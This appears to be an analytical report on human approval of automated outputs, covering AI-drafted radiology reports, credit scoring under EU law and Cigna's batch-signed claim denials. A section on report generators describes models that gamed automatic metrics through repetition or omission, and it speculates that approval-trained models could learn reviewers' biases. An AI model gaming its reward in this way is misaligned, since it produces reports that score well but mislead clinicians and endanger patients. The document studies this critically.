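Data about approval is much easier to collect than data about correctness. Reporting software can collect drafts, edits and signatures within minutes, as a by-product of the work. Evidence about whether the report was right arrives weeks or years later, often in another department's records, and someone has to link it to the report.

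A radiologist's edits to an AI-drafted report are ambiguous. The radiologist may delete a sentence because it is false or because they would have worded it differently, and may leave one unchanged because they agree with it or because they didn't read it.

Some software is designed to reduce edits that are only a matter of taste. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes a research collaboration in which one company's model drafts the report and software from a second company, Jacobian, adapts the draft to the habits of the radiologist and the department. When the radiologist adds a finding, Jacobian's software sends it to the drafting model, which re-examines the images and updates the draft.

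If radiologists have less to reword, their edits are more likely to be corrections. When the model redrafts, it could update the rest of the report to match a correct addition, but it could also spread a mistaken one if it defers too readily to the radiologist. Using the edits to train the model for future patients would be a separate step from revising the current report.

### What a breakthrough designation allows

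In June 2026 Aidoc (2026), a company that sells medical AI, announced that the FDA had granted "Breakthrough Device Designation" to First Read, its software for drafting chest X-ray reports. The FDA gives this status to technologies that could significantly improve the diagnosis of severe diseases and that address an unmet need. The designation speeds up development and review but isn't permission to sell the product. Aidoc says in a footnote that First Read is investigational and "has not been cleared or approved by the FDA".

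The designation covers four life-threatening findings, but Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that the drafts are meant to cover more than 100. A radiologist signs the whole report, including statements about findings the designation doesn't cover.

Yesil (2026), in *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, reports that Harrison.Rad 2, a drafting model from the Australian company Harrison.ai, also has the designation but remains investigational. In preliminary studies, the model cut reporting times by 49% and identified 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed when working alone. These figures are hard to judge without a count of false alarms, because a model that reported every possible abnormality would miss none.

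According to Radiology Business' *Imaging artificial intelligence firm Harrison.ai scores FDA breakthrough device designations*, Harrison.ai said that only 13% of devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation had received 510(k) authorisation. This is the FDA's usual route to market, for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Harrison.ai's software for detecting a build-up of fluid in the brain is one of the authorised devices.

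A third drafting product, Cognita CXR, comes from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, whose main business is reading scans for hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* reports the company's claim that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with it and detected certain findings 16% to 65% better. The developer and many of the radiologists who might approve its drafts belong to the same corporate group, which could make it easier for the developer to collect their edits.

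FDA authorisation would let these companies sell their software, but Medicare's signature rule would still apply. Aidoc promises to preserve "clinician oversight and final approval" and names automation bias as a known risk of AI-written reports.

### Why acceptance can rise when the drafts stay the same

Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how radiologists' behaviour changed as they got used to AI drafts. As Stempniak describes the study, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays from a public collection using KARA-CXR, a research model that drafted the findings but not the overall conclusion or any recommendations. Over the experiment, average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts that the radiologists accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

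The radiologists used the same fixed model throughout, so the increase in acceptance came either from easier X-rays or from a change in the radiologists. They accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. For the mix of X-rays alone to explain the increase, the share of normal ones would have had to rise by about 34 percentage points, which seems unlikely. A change in the radiologists is the better explanation, but that change could be good or bad.

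Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 drafts are correct, and that radiologists at first accept 486 correct drafts and 60 wrong ones, which gives the initial acceptance rate of 54.6%. To reach 60.2%, they must accept 56 more drafts per 1,000.

| | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 486 | 60 | 54.6% |
| Later, with less needless rewording | 542 | 60 | 60.2% |
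| Later, with less careful checking | 486 | 116 | 60.2% |

These inputs are invented, apart from the acceptance rates. In one case the radiologists have learned to leave good drafts alone, and in the other they let through almost twice as many errors. Either change would make them faster, so the shorter reading time doesn't show which one happened.

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies, ideally in working hospitals, should test whether long exposure to AI drafts changes what radiologists are willing to accept. They also doubt that the time saved is large enough to matter clinically. The lower acceptance rate for abnormal X-rays is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the radiologists weren't approving everything automatically. But reports on abnormal X-rays have more to describe, so the lower rate may partly reflect more rewording.

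### Missed findings among accepted reports

In a large chest X-ray study, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. According to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, the AI reports missed findings in 18.5% of cases and the radiologists' reports in 17.8%. Each percentage is based on 8,580 reports. A rough calculation that treats the reports as independent suggests that the gap in acceptance is real but that the gap in missed findings could easily be due to chance.

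On these figures the AI was nearly as good as the radiologists, and readers approved its reports nearly as often, as one would hope if approval tracked correctness. The totals don't show whether the readers rejected the right reports, however. They accepted 6,047 AI reports, and 1,584 AI reports missed something. Depending on how many of those 1,584 the readers rejected, anywhere from none to 26% of the accepted reports had a missed finding, and the detection rate for missed findings could be anything from 100% to zero. A researcher with the original data could calculate that rate by counting missed findings among the accepted reports.

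Doctors' preferences have the same weakness. In another chest X-ray study in the review, doctors judged AI reports to be as good as or better than the alternative in 77.7% of cases in one collection and 56.1% in another, yet clinically significant errors persisted. The review covers 101 studies and rates none of them at low risk of bias. It recommends that researchers report omissions and invented findings alongside acceptance, so that readers could see when doctors accept reports containing these errors.

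### A pilot with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure how well radiologists catch mistakes in drafts by seeding the drafts with known errors. Acosta and colleagues did this in a study where one fully qualified radiologist and two in training each read the same 20 chest CT scans, alternating between AI drafts and the usual template. GPT-4 created the drafts by inserting findings from the original human reports into a normal template. In half the cases, it then added one to three errors, such as inventing an abnormality or omitting one.

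With the drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with the drafts and 0.38 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result is encouraging because half the drafts contained deliberate errors. But the averages correspond to about 8 errors in 30 reports with AI and about 11 in 29 without it, so the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. It also counted all significant errors in the signed reports but didn't report what share of the deliberate errors the readers caught, which its design is ideal for measuring. The time savings were uneven, and one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds.

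The highlighting may have helped more with invented abnormalities than with missed ones. The system highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was real. When a draft missed an abnormality, it described the area as normal in an unhighlighted line. The mammography readers in the UK study had trouble with this kind of error.

Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of the four co-founded it. The team describes the study as a pilot and calls for a large trial with real AI drafts.

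### Evidence that drafts help

The strongest evidence against the worry about false approvals comes from studies that compare signed reports with and without AI. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read from more than 20,000 chest X-rays and CT scans. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which involved First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, which scores how closely one radiologist agrees with another's report.

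| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |

If the drafts caused the difference, they prevented about 15 important discrepancies per 1,000 X-rays and 20 per 1,000 CT scans, which would be a large benefit. With this many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, better radiologists might have been keener to use First Read, or radiologists might have used it on easier scans. The developer released the results itself and calls them preliminary. It also describes the study as "peer-review", which here means radiologists checking one another's reports, not a journal's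 review of the research.

The study at Northwestern Medicine, the Chicago health system described earlier, took place in ordinary clinical work. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists completed their reports 15.5% faster with the drafts, in about 160 seconds instead of 189. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy. That rules out a large drop in accuracy but not a moderate change, because even if 4.8% of reports contained an important discrepancy, as in the First Read comparison group, a sample of 800 would include fewer than 40 of them.

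Both studies are more relevant to patients than an experiment with 20 scans, and neither is evidence that AI drafts made reports worse overall. They are weaker evidence about false approvals, because a tool can help overall while still leading radiologists into some errors, as with mammograms. If First Read does cut important discrepancies by 15 per 1,000 X-rays, it might prevent 15 and cause none, or prevent 25 and cause 10.

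Like the people who sign off on reports, the reviewers in these studies read a finished report and decide whether they agree with it, so they might also approve a fluent report that omits something subtle. Blinding stops them from favouring or marking down AI reports because AI wrote them, but they could still favour persuasive text. Comparing the reports with later scans, operations or biopsies would avoid this problem.

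### How report generators game their scores

A model that learns to get high scores can produce very odd radiology reports. In two documented cases, the scores came from automatic metrics, programs that compare a draft with the report a radiologist wrote for the same image. The models exploited these metrics but didn't fool any radiologists.

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, trained the chest X-ray model CheXagent to score well on GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors. CheXagent wrote four reports for each image, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring report to the lowest-scoring one. With one common training method, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4.

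The extra words were mostly repetition. One plausible explanation is that GREEN sometimes counted the same correct finding more than once. For reports longer than the radiologist's version, Hein and colleagues then divided the score by the report's relative length. Using this adjusted score to choose the training settings brought the average report length down to 68.7 words.

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, saw the opposite result with RadGraph-F1. This metric extracts the medical terms in a report and the relations between them, such as an abnormality and its location, and measures how well they match those in the radiologist's report. The researchers had a model write eight reports per image and trained it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. They repeated the training with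 other metrics, including RadCliQ, which combines several scores. They used a separate program, CheXbert, to check whether the model's reports named the same findings as the radiologists' reports.

| Metric used as the reward | Average length in characters | RadGraph-F1 score | CheXbert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 |
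| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length. The RadGraph-F1 score rose slightly, but agreement on the findings fell sharply. RadGraph-F1 penalises unsupported statements as well as omissions, so the model had presumably learned to make only a few safe statements. Training on RadCliQ worked much better and raised the RadGraph-F1 score more than training on a version of RadGraph-F1 did.

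Training on radiologists' approval instead of these metrics would probably remove the repetition but might leave the omissions. Radiologists would notice a report that repeated itself for 140 words and delete most of it. If a report was very short, radiologists who studied the image first would see what was missing, but those who mainly read the draft would find nothing to correct, because every statement in it might be true. This is a guess based on how the metrics failed, and neither study tested it.

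### Radiologists' edits as training data

Training can make drafts easier to approve only if the developer uses radiologists' edits or approvals. Knowtex openly uses this kind of feedback from doctors on their notes of patient visits. The two research groups that trained X-ray models used automatic metrics instead because, as Hein and colleagues explain, paying radiologists to compare reports on the necessary scale would be prohibitively expensive. Neither paper is evidence that a company trains its drafting model on approvals. Without such evidence, the argument about sign-off rules in radiology rests only on a plausible incentive.

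A sign-off rule changes who pays for radiologists' feedback. Hein and colleagues were thinking of radiologists whom a developer would have to pay for their ratings. Where a radiologist must finalise every report anyway, the hospital has already paid for a judgement on every draft. When the radiologist edits a draft, the developer can pair the signed version, as the good report, with the original, as the bad one. Drafts that pass unchanged are useful too. KTO, one of the training methods that Hein and colleagues tested, needs only a label marking each report as desirable or not, so "accepted" and "changed" would do. In their experiments, which derived the labels from automatic metrics, KTO was among the most effective methods.

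A developer would still need access to the edits. A hospital may refuse to share them, and privacy law may restrict what it can share. Access would be simplest for a hospital that built its own model, or for a company that both develops the software and employs the radiologists.

Signed reports can also influence a model when nobody records any edits. Both research groups scored their models against radiologists' reports from routine care, treating them as correct. As with cancers that nobody followed up, a model could learn to repeat the radiologists' misses. The archives they used are old enough that radiologists wrote the reports without AI drafts. In a newer archive, some signed reports would have started as AI drafts, and some of those would be false approvals. A model trained on them would score higher for repeating any of its predecessor's mistakes that a radiologist had signed.

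The invented figures for Hong and colleagues' study illustrate what a model would learn from a log of approvals. At the start, the radiologists change 454 of 1,000 drafts. Of those 454, 240 are wrong and the other 214 are correct drafts that the radiologists reworded. A model trained only on whether each draft was accepted or changed would be under almost as much pressure to change its style as to fix its mistakes. The developer could reduce this problem by sorting the edits into corrections and rewording. But sorting the edits would not find the 60 wrong drafts that the radiologists accepted, and the model would be trained on those as examples of good work.

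## Credit scores and the bank employee who decides

A radiologist whose hospital takes part in Medicare must sign every report, but a European bank can often choose whether a person decides on a loan. EU law imposes extra conditions if software decides alone, most of which don't apply if a person decides. A bank may therefore want a human approver mainly to show that it has one. In lending, approving an output means following the software's recommendation, which may be to refuse the loan.

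The conditions come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

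Firms may automate such decisions only when automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An approver is valuable to the bank because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee really makes the decision, the bank doesn't need one of the three exceptions.

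### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other firms. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her her score, 85.96%, and described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not explain how it had weighed the information. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

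The woman complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse and went to court after it rejected her complaint. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, that it could, at least when the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

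The court reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. It also concluded that the score affected applicants significantly because, as the German court had found, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

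The judgment mentions only "the bank" and doesn't describe an employee who formally decided but always followed the score. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, read the ruling as meaning that a process remains automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. That fits the court's reasoning, but the ruling was about SCHUFA's score and didn't settle how much an employee must do before a bank's own decision counts as human. The AI Act's oversight duties will also cover credit scoring, but not before December 2027.

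Verfassungsblog points out that the same score can be a decision at one bank, which refuses everyone below a threshold, but not at another, which treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each client will use the score. One possible solution is to treat every credit score as a decision. Verfassungsblog compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use them. Under such a rule, adding an employee would not remove the duty to explain a score, so there would be less reason to add one for show.

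### Enforcement and a possible change in the law

The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that two authorities took action over automated refusals in September 2025. In the Austrian case, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. It held that KSV1870, the agency that supplied the score, had made an automated decision without a valid exception. KSV1870 may no longer calculate the consumer's scores for automated decisions without the consumer's consent.

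In Hamburg, the authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had rejected credit card applications automatically and, when customers asked why, sent them boilerplate instead of a meaningful explanation.

Neither case tested whether a person who approves decisions in name only is enough, because neither firm had used one. A bank's lawyers could conclude from the decisions that having no person in the process is risky, but not how much that person would have to do. The Austrian authority also accepted that automated screening was necessary for the energy supplier's contracts, and reprimanded the supplier only for giving too little information. A firm can therefore sometimes lawfully refuse a customer without anyone's approval, which makes the first of the three links weaker for credit than for radiology.

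In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that could weaken it further. The change was part of a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's rules. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a rule allowing automated decisions under certain conditions. The first compromise text among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

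Part of it seems to have returned in a May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The draft keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but its preamble states that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament didn't have one yet, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks can't start until it does. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

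If lenders could automate more freely, they would have less reason to pay someone to click "confirm". That would eliminate some approvals given without real review, but it could also remove employees who do correct the software.

### What a record of human involvement shows

A lender that automates its decisions must qualify for an exception, explain the decisions on request and offer a review afterwards. Züger and colleagues cite a more recent CJEU judgment that makes the explanation more demanding. Firms must describe the procedure "actually applied" in terms that let people understand which of their data the firm used and how. A lender can avoid many of these duties by having employees make the decisions.

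The easiest way for a lender to qualify is to change the record without changing how it makes decisions. The lender sends each recommendation to an employee, who confirms it, and the system stores the employee's name and the time. Züger and colleagues write that Article 22 has led firms to include humans "pro forma" in increasingly automated processes, though they don't estimate how common this is.

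The name and time, like a signature on an X-ray report, show little about how carefully anyone looked. Even a long gap between two confirmations may only mean that the employee left a file open. Written reasons are more informative, but a language model could draft them, and the employee would then be approving both the refusal and its explanation.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, following a credit score "in almost all cases" is evidence that the score is the decision. A lender and its scoring agency could therefore both benefit if bank employees sometimes disagreed with the score, whereas in most of the cases so far, a high approval rate was good for everyone who wanted to sell or use the system.

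A lender could produce that disagreement without its employees using any judgement. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and employees meet a quota by overruling 50 at random. On average, they correct 0.5 errors and overrule 49.5 correct recommendations. They reject 5% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so their discriminating power is zero. The lender's records would still show employees overruling the software in 50 of every 1,000 cases. A lower approval rate therefore proves as little about judgement as a high one.

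The best evidence in a file that an employee reviewed the application would be a relevant fact that the software didn't have. An employee who writes "agrees with score" may have done nothing, while one who writes that the applicant's pension starts in ten months has probably talked to the applicant or read a document.

### Advisers, analysts and a traffic light

The pension example comes from a study by Züger and colleagues, who examined how German lenders divide work between software and staff. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included people from SCHUFA, the financial regulator and debt counselling. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

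A typical application starts with a front-desk adviser or an online form. The bank's software combines its own data, such as income and account history, with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other information and decide largely independently.

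Staff can also overrule the light or bypass the software. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The money would easily last until his pension began, but the software treated him as having no income. Another interviewee said an employee had manually handled a home loan for parents on parental leave because they didn't fit the standard process.

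Human judgement can hurt applicants too. An adviser recalled colleagues who turned down a customer because someone else in the same line of business had once defaulted. A researcher described a lender that would reject an application with good figures if the employee had a bad gut feeling.

The yellow light directs the analyst's time to cases where the software has low confidence, which is much better than asking someone to confirm every result. But it doesn't help when the software gives a wrong result with high confidence. The man with the severance payment would get a red light, and his chance of a loan would depend on an adviser noticing the problem and being willing to act on it. Someone who applies online may have no adviser, and one banking expert complained that online forms had no free-text field for explaining an unusual situation.

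Lenders' staff told Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions. That may be true of yellow cases, but a very low score still leads almost automatically to refusal. The researchers didn't measure how often employees overruled the software or how often they were right to, so the study shows that employees at these banks can use judgement, but not how much they do.

The second link is weak here as well. According to the interviewees, the software follows rules set by the bank's management and doesn't use machine learning, although some of the staff who work with it call it AI. It therefore can't learn from approvals by itself. Managers could still adjust the rules to reduce overrides, or narrow the range of scores that produces a yellow light, but the study reports no case of this.

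Employees respond to their own incentives. Züger and colleagues note that an employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on how much the bank lends. Employees may also be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for a single mistake.

### Loan officers who worked for the model's approval

In research that predates generative AI, the economists Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl found that rewarding loan officers for lending volume can lead them to alter applicants' data. At the German bank they studied, which offered such a reward, an internal rating model determined whether a consumer loan could go ahead. When an application fell short, officers changed the data and re-entered it until the application passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

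Suppose the model passes only applicants who have at least €500 left each month after expenses. An officer enters an income of €2,400 and expenses of €1,950, which leaves €450, and the model rejects the loan. The officer then decides that €1,900 is a fairer estimate of the expenses, and the loan passes, although nothing about the borrower has changed.

In this case people optimised for a machine's approval, the reverse of the arrangement in the rest of this report. The bank's procedure required that approval, the officers had a reason to seek it, and the approval rate could rise without any improvement in the loans. Fatigue, haste and a confident tone could not affect the model, but it could still approve bad loans because the officers controlled its inputs. A careful human approver is vulnerable in the same way if all their information comes from the system they are supposed to check.

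Advisers sometimes have good reason to re-enter an applicant's data. The first estimate of expenses may be wrong, and finding a way to enter an unusual income may help both the applicant and the bank. If the log records only the final figures, a reviewer can't use it to tell these legitimate changes from cheating. A log of every attempt would at least show when an adviser kept changing the figures until the loan passed.

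### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Bank employees might also be expected to stop software from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much of the money to return.

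The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Their pay depended on how many sums the chosen applicant had solved or how much of the loan that applicant had repaid. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI.

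The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, its advice influenced them as much as the fair AI's advice influenced the other group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

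Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They ignored the fair AI's advice about as readily as the discriminatory AI's, which suggests that they failed to distinguish between the two, although the result is easy to misread as rubber-stamping.

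Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Participants favoured women when they had no AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

The experiment also shows that a lending recommendation can be accurate and still be wrong because it discriminates. The generic AI predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one on the researchers' data (91.7% against 84.5%), though they didn't test either on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

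### How approval could teach a system prejudice

In an earlier conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues wrote that participants tended to endorse AI suggestions that matched their own discriminatory preferences. If so, a system trained on approvals could learn those preferences.

The published paper is less clear. It reports that participants' own preferences influenced their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Yet its conclusion states that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs, and it gives no figure for that comparison.

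Both statements can be true. A manager who tends to choose men will agree more often with a recommendation to hire a man than with one to hire a woman, even if the AI does nothing to strengthen that preference. The abstract's claim therefore holds up only in the weak sense that people agree more with advice that matches their existing preferences. The evidence doesn't show that AI advice strengthens their prejudices.

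The weak version is enough to mislead a system that learns from approvals. Suppose a manager repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman who are equally good and picks the man 55% of the time, and that a recommendation moves the choice five percentage points towards the person recommended.

| Recommendation | Man chosen | Recommendation followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | – |
| The man half the time, the woman half the time | 55% | 55% |
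| Always the woman | 50% | 50% |
| Always the man | 60% | 60% |

These numbers are invented. The manager's preference is equally strong in every row, as in the published results, but a system that maximises approval will always recommend the man. This turns a mild preference into a fixed rule and raises men's share of the places from 55% to 60%. The approval rate also rises, although the chosen applicants are no better.

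Removing gender from the data would make this harder to learn, but other information, such as income, could partly stand in for it. The manager would also be a poor safeguard, because the recommendations they most need to challenge are the ones that seem most natural to them.

This danger remains hypothetical in lending. Gaudeul and colleagues trained their AI on how applicants performed, not on whom the professionals approved, and the German lenders in the other study used fixed rules. But the danger could arise if a lender replaced those rules with a model trained on its employees' past decisions.

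### Applicants who never get to repay

Training the software on whether borrowers repay would avoid copying employees' opinions, but that evidence is slow to arrive and incomplete. A borrower may default in the fourth year of a five-year loan. By then the bank may have replaced the software, and the employee who approved the loan may have left.

Refusals are a bigger problem, because the lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The applicant might borrow elsewhere, but the terms would be different and the first lender might never hear about it. Missed cancers in mammography also tend to stay hidden, but some eventually come to light, whereas a wrongly refused loan is usually never discovered. So the lender can't calculate how often its employees catch these errors.

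The gap also affects the next version of the software. If the current version treats parents on leave as having no income, the bank will lend to few of them and have little data on how well they repay. A model trained on the bank's past loans could then repeat the mistake. Loans that an employee approves against the software's recommendation provide some of the missing data, so overruling the software can help later applicants as well as the current one. If employees stop overruling it, the bank loses that data.

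The Joint Research Centre experiment avoided this problem because all 528 applicants had done their sums and returned their money before anyone chose among them. A bank could get similar evidence by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would have to accept some extra defaults and would still have to wait to see who repaid.

Without such evidence, an employee's own record can be misleading. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 people, of whom 95 would repay, and the bank earns €500 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default. An employee who overrules all 100 refusals earns the bank €47,500 and loses it €25,000, a net gain of €22,500. Their file will show five bad loans that the software advised against. A colleague who confirms all 100 refusals costs the bank that €22,500 and has no bad loans on file.

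## Insurance denials and foreclosure papers signed in bulk

A system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, let doctors sign claim denials in batches, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed in March 2023. According to ProPublica, many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An insurer can pay a claim without involving a doctor, so the sign-off rule covers only denials, and approving the system's output means agreeing not to pay.

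### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each medically necessary. When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks whether the list pairs the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed the denials electronically, in batches, without opening a patient's file. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

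Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had found the deficiency his own doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would almost certainly have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer finally read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

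Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would probably never come to light. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair later pointed out that about 80% of certain Cigna denials of requests for approval before treatment were overturned. That figure is weak evidence of how many PxDx denials were wrong, because it covers a different kind of denial and people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

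### Why Cigna stopped paying small claims

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said the company used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, cost up to a few hundred dollars.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having until then paid for every such test without review. The company estimated that PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved. With batch signing, the doctor's time cost almost nothing, and Cigna added the test.

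Requiring a doctor's review had therefore unintentionally protected patients by making small claims too expensive to be worth denying. PxDx removed that protection without any change in the law.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) answered that PxDx speeds up payment and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system, PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and a patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Patients have already been treated, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for the unpaid amount. The company also said its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, but Muney was certain that PxDx had helped Cigna's own profits.

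These percentages are consistent with ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about five million claims in two months, which is plausible for an insurer covering 18 million people.

The main disagreement is about what the doctors did. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's, reports the company's account that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even by that account, the doctors mostly saw the information the software had already compared. They could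 catch a faulty match, but they were unlikely to notice that a particular patient needed the test for a reason the codes didn't capture.

### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and state law required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. Cigna argued that its PxDx system satisfied both requirements because the company's doctors used it to approve or deny claims.

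Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was in effect reading the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with their plain language. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took or what they looked at.

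The plaintiffs also lost on several points. Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three couldn't challenge its use.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to file their request to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

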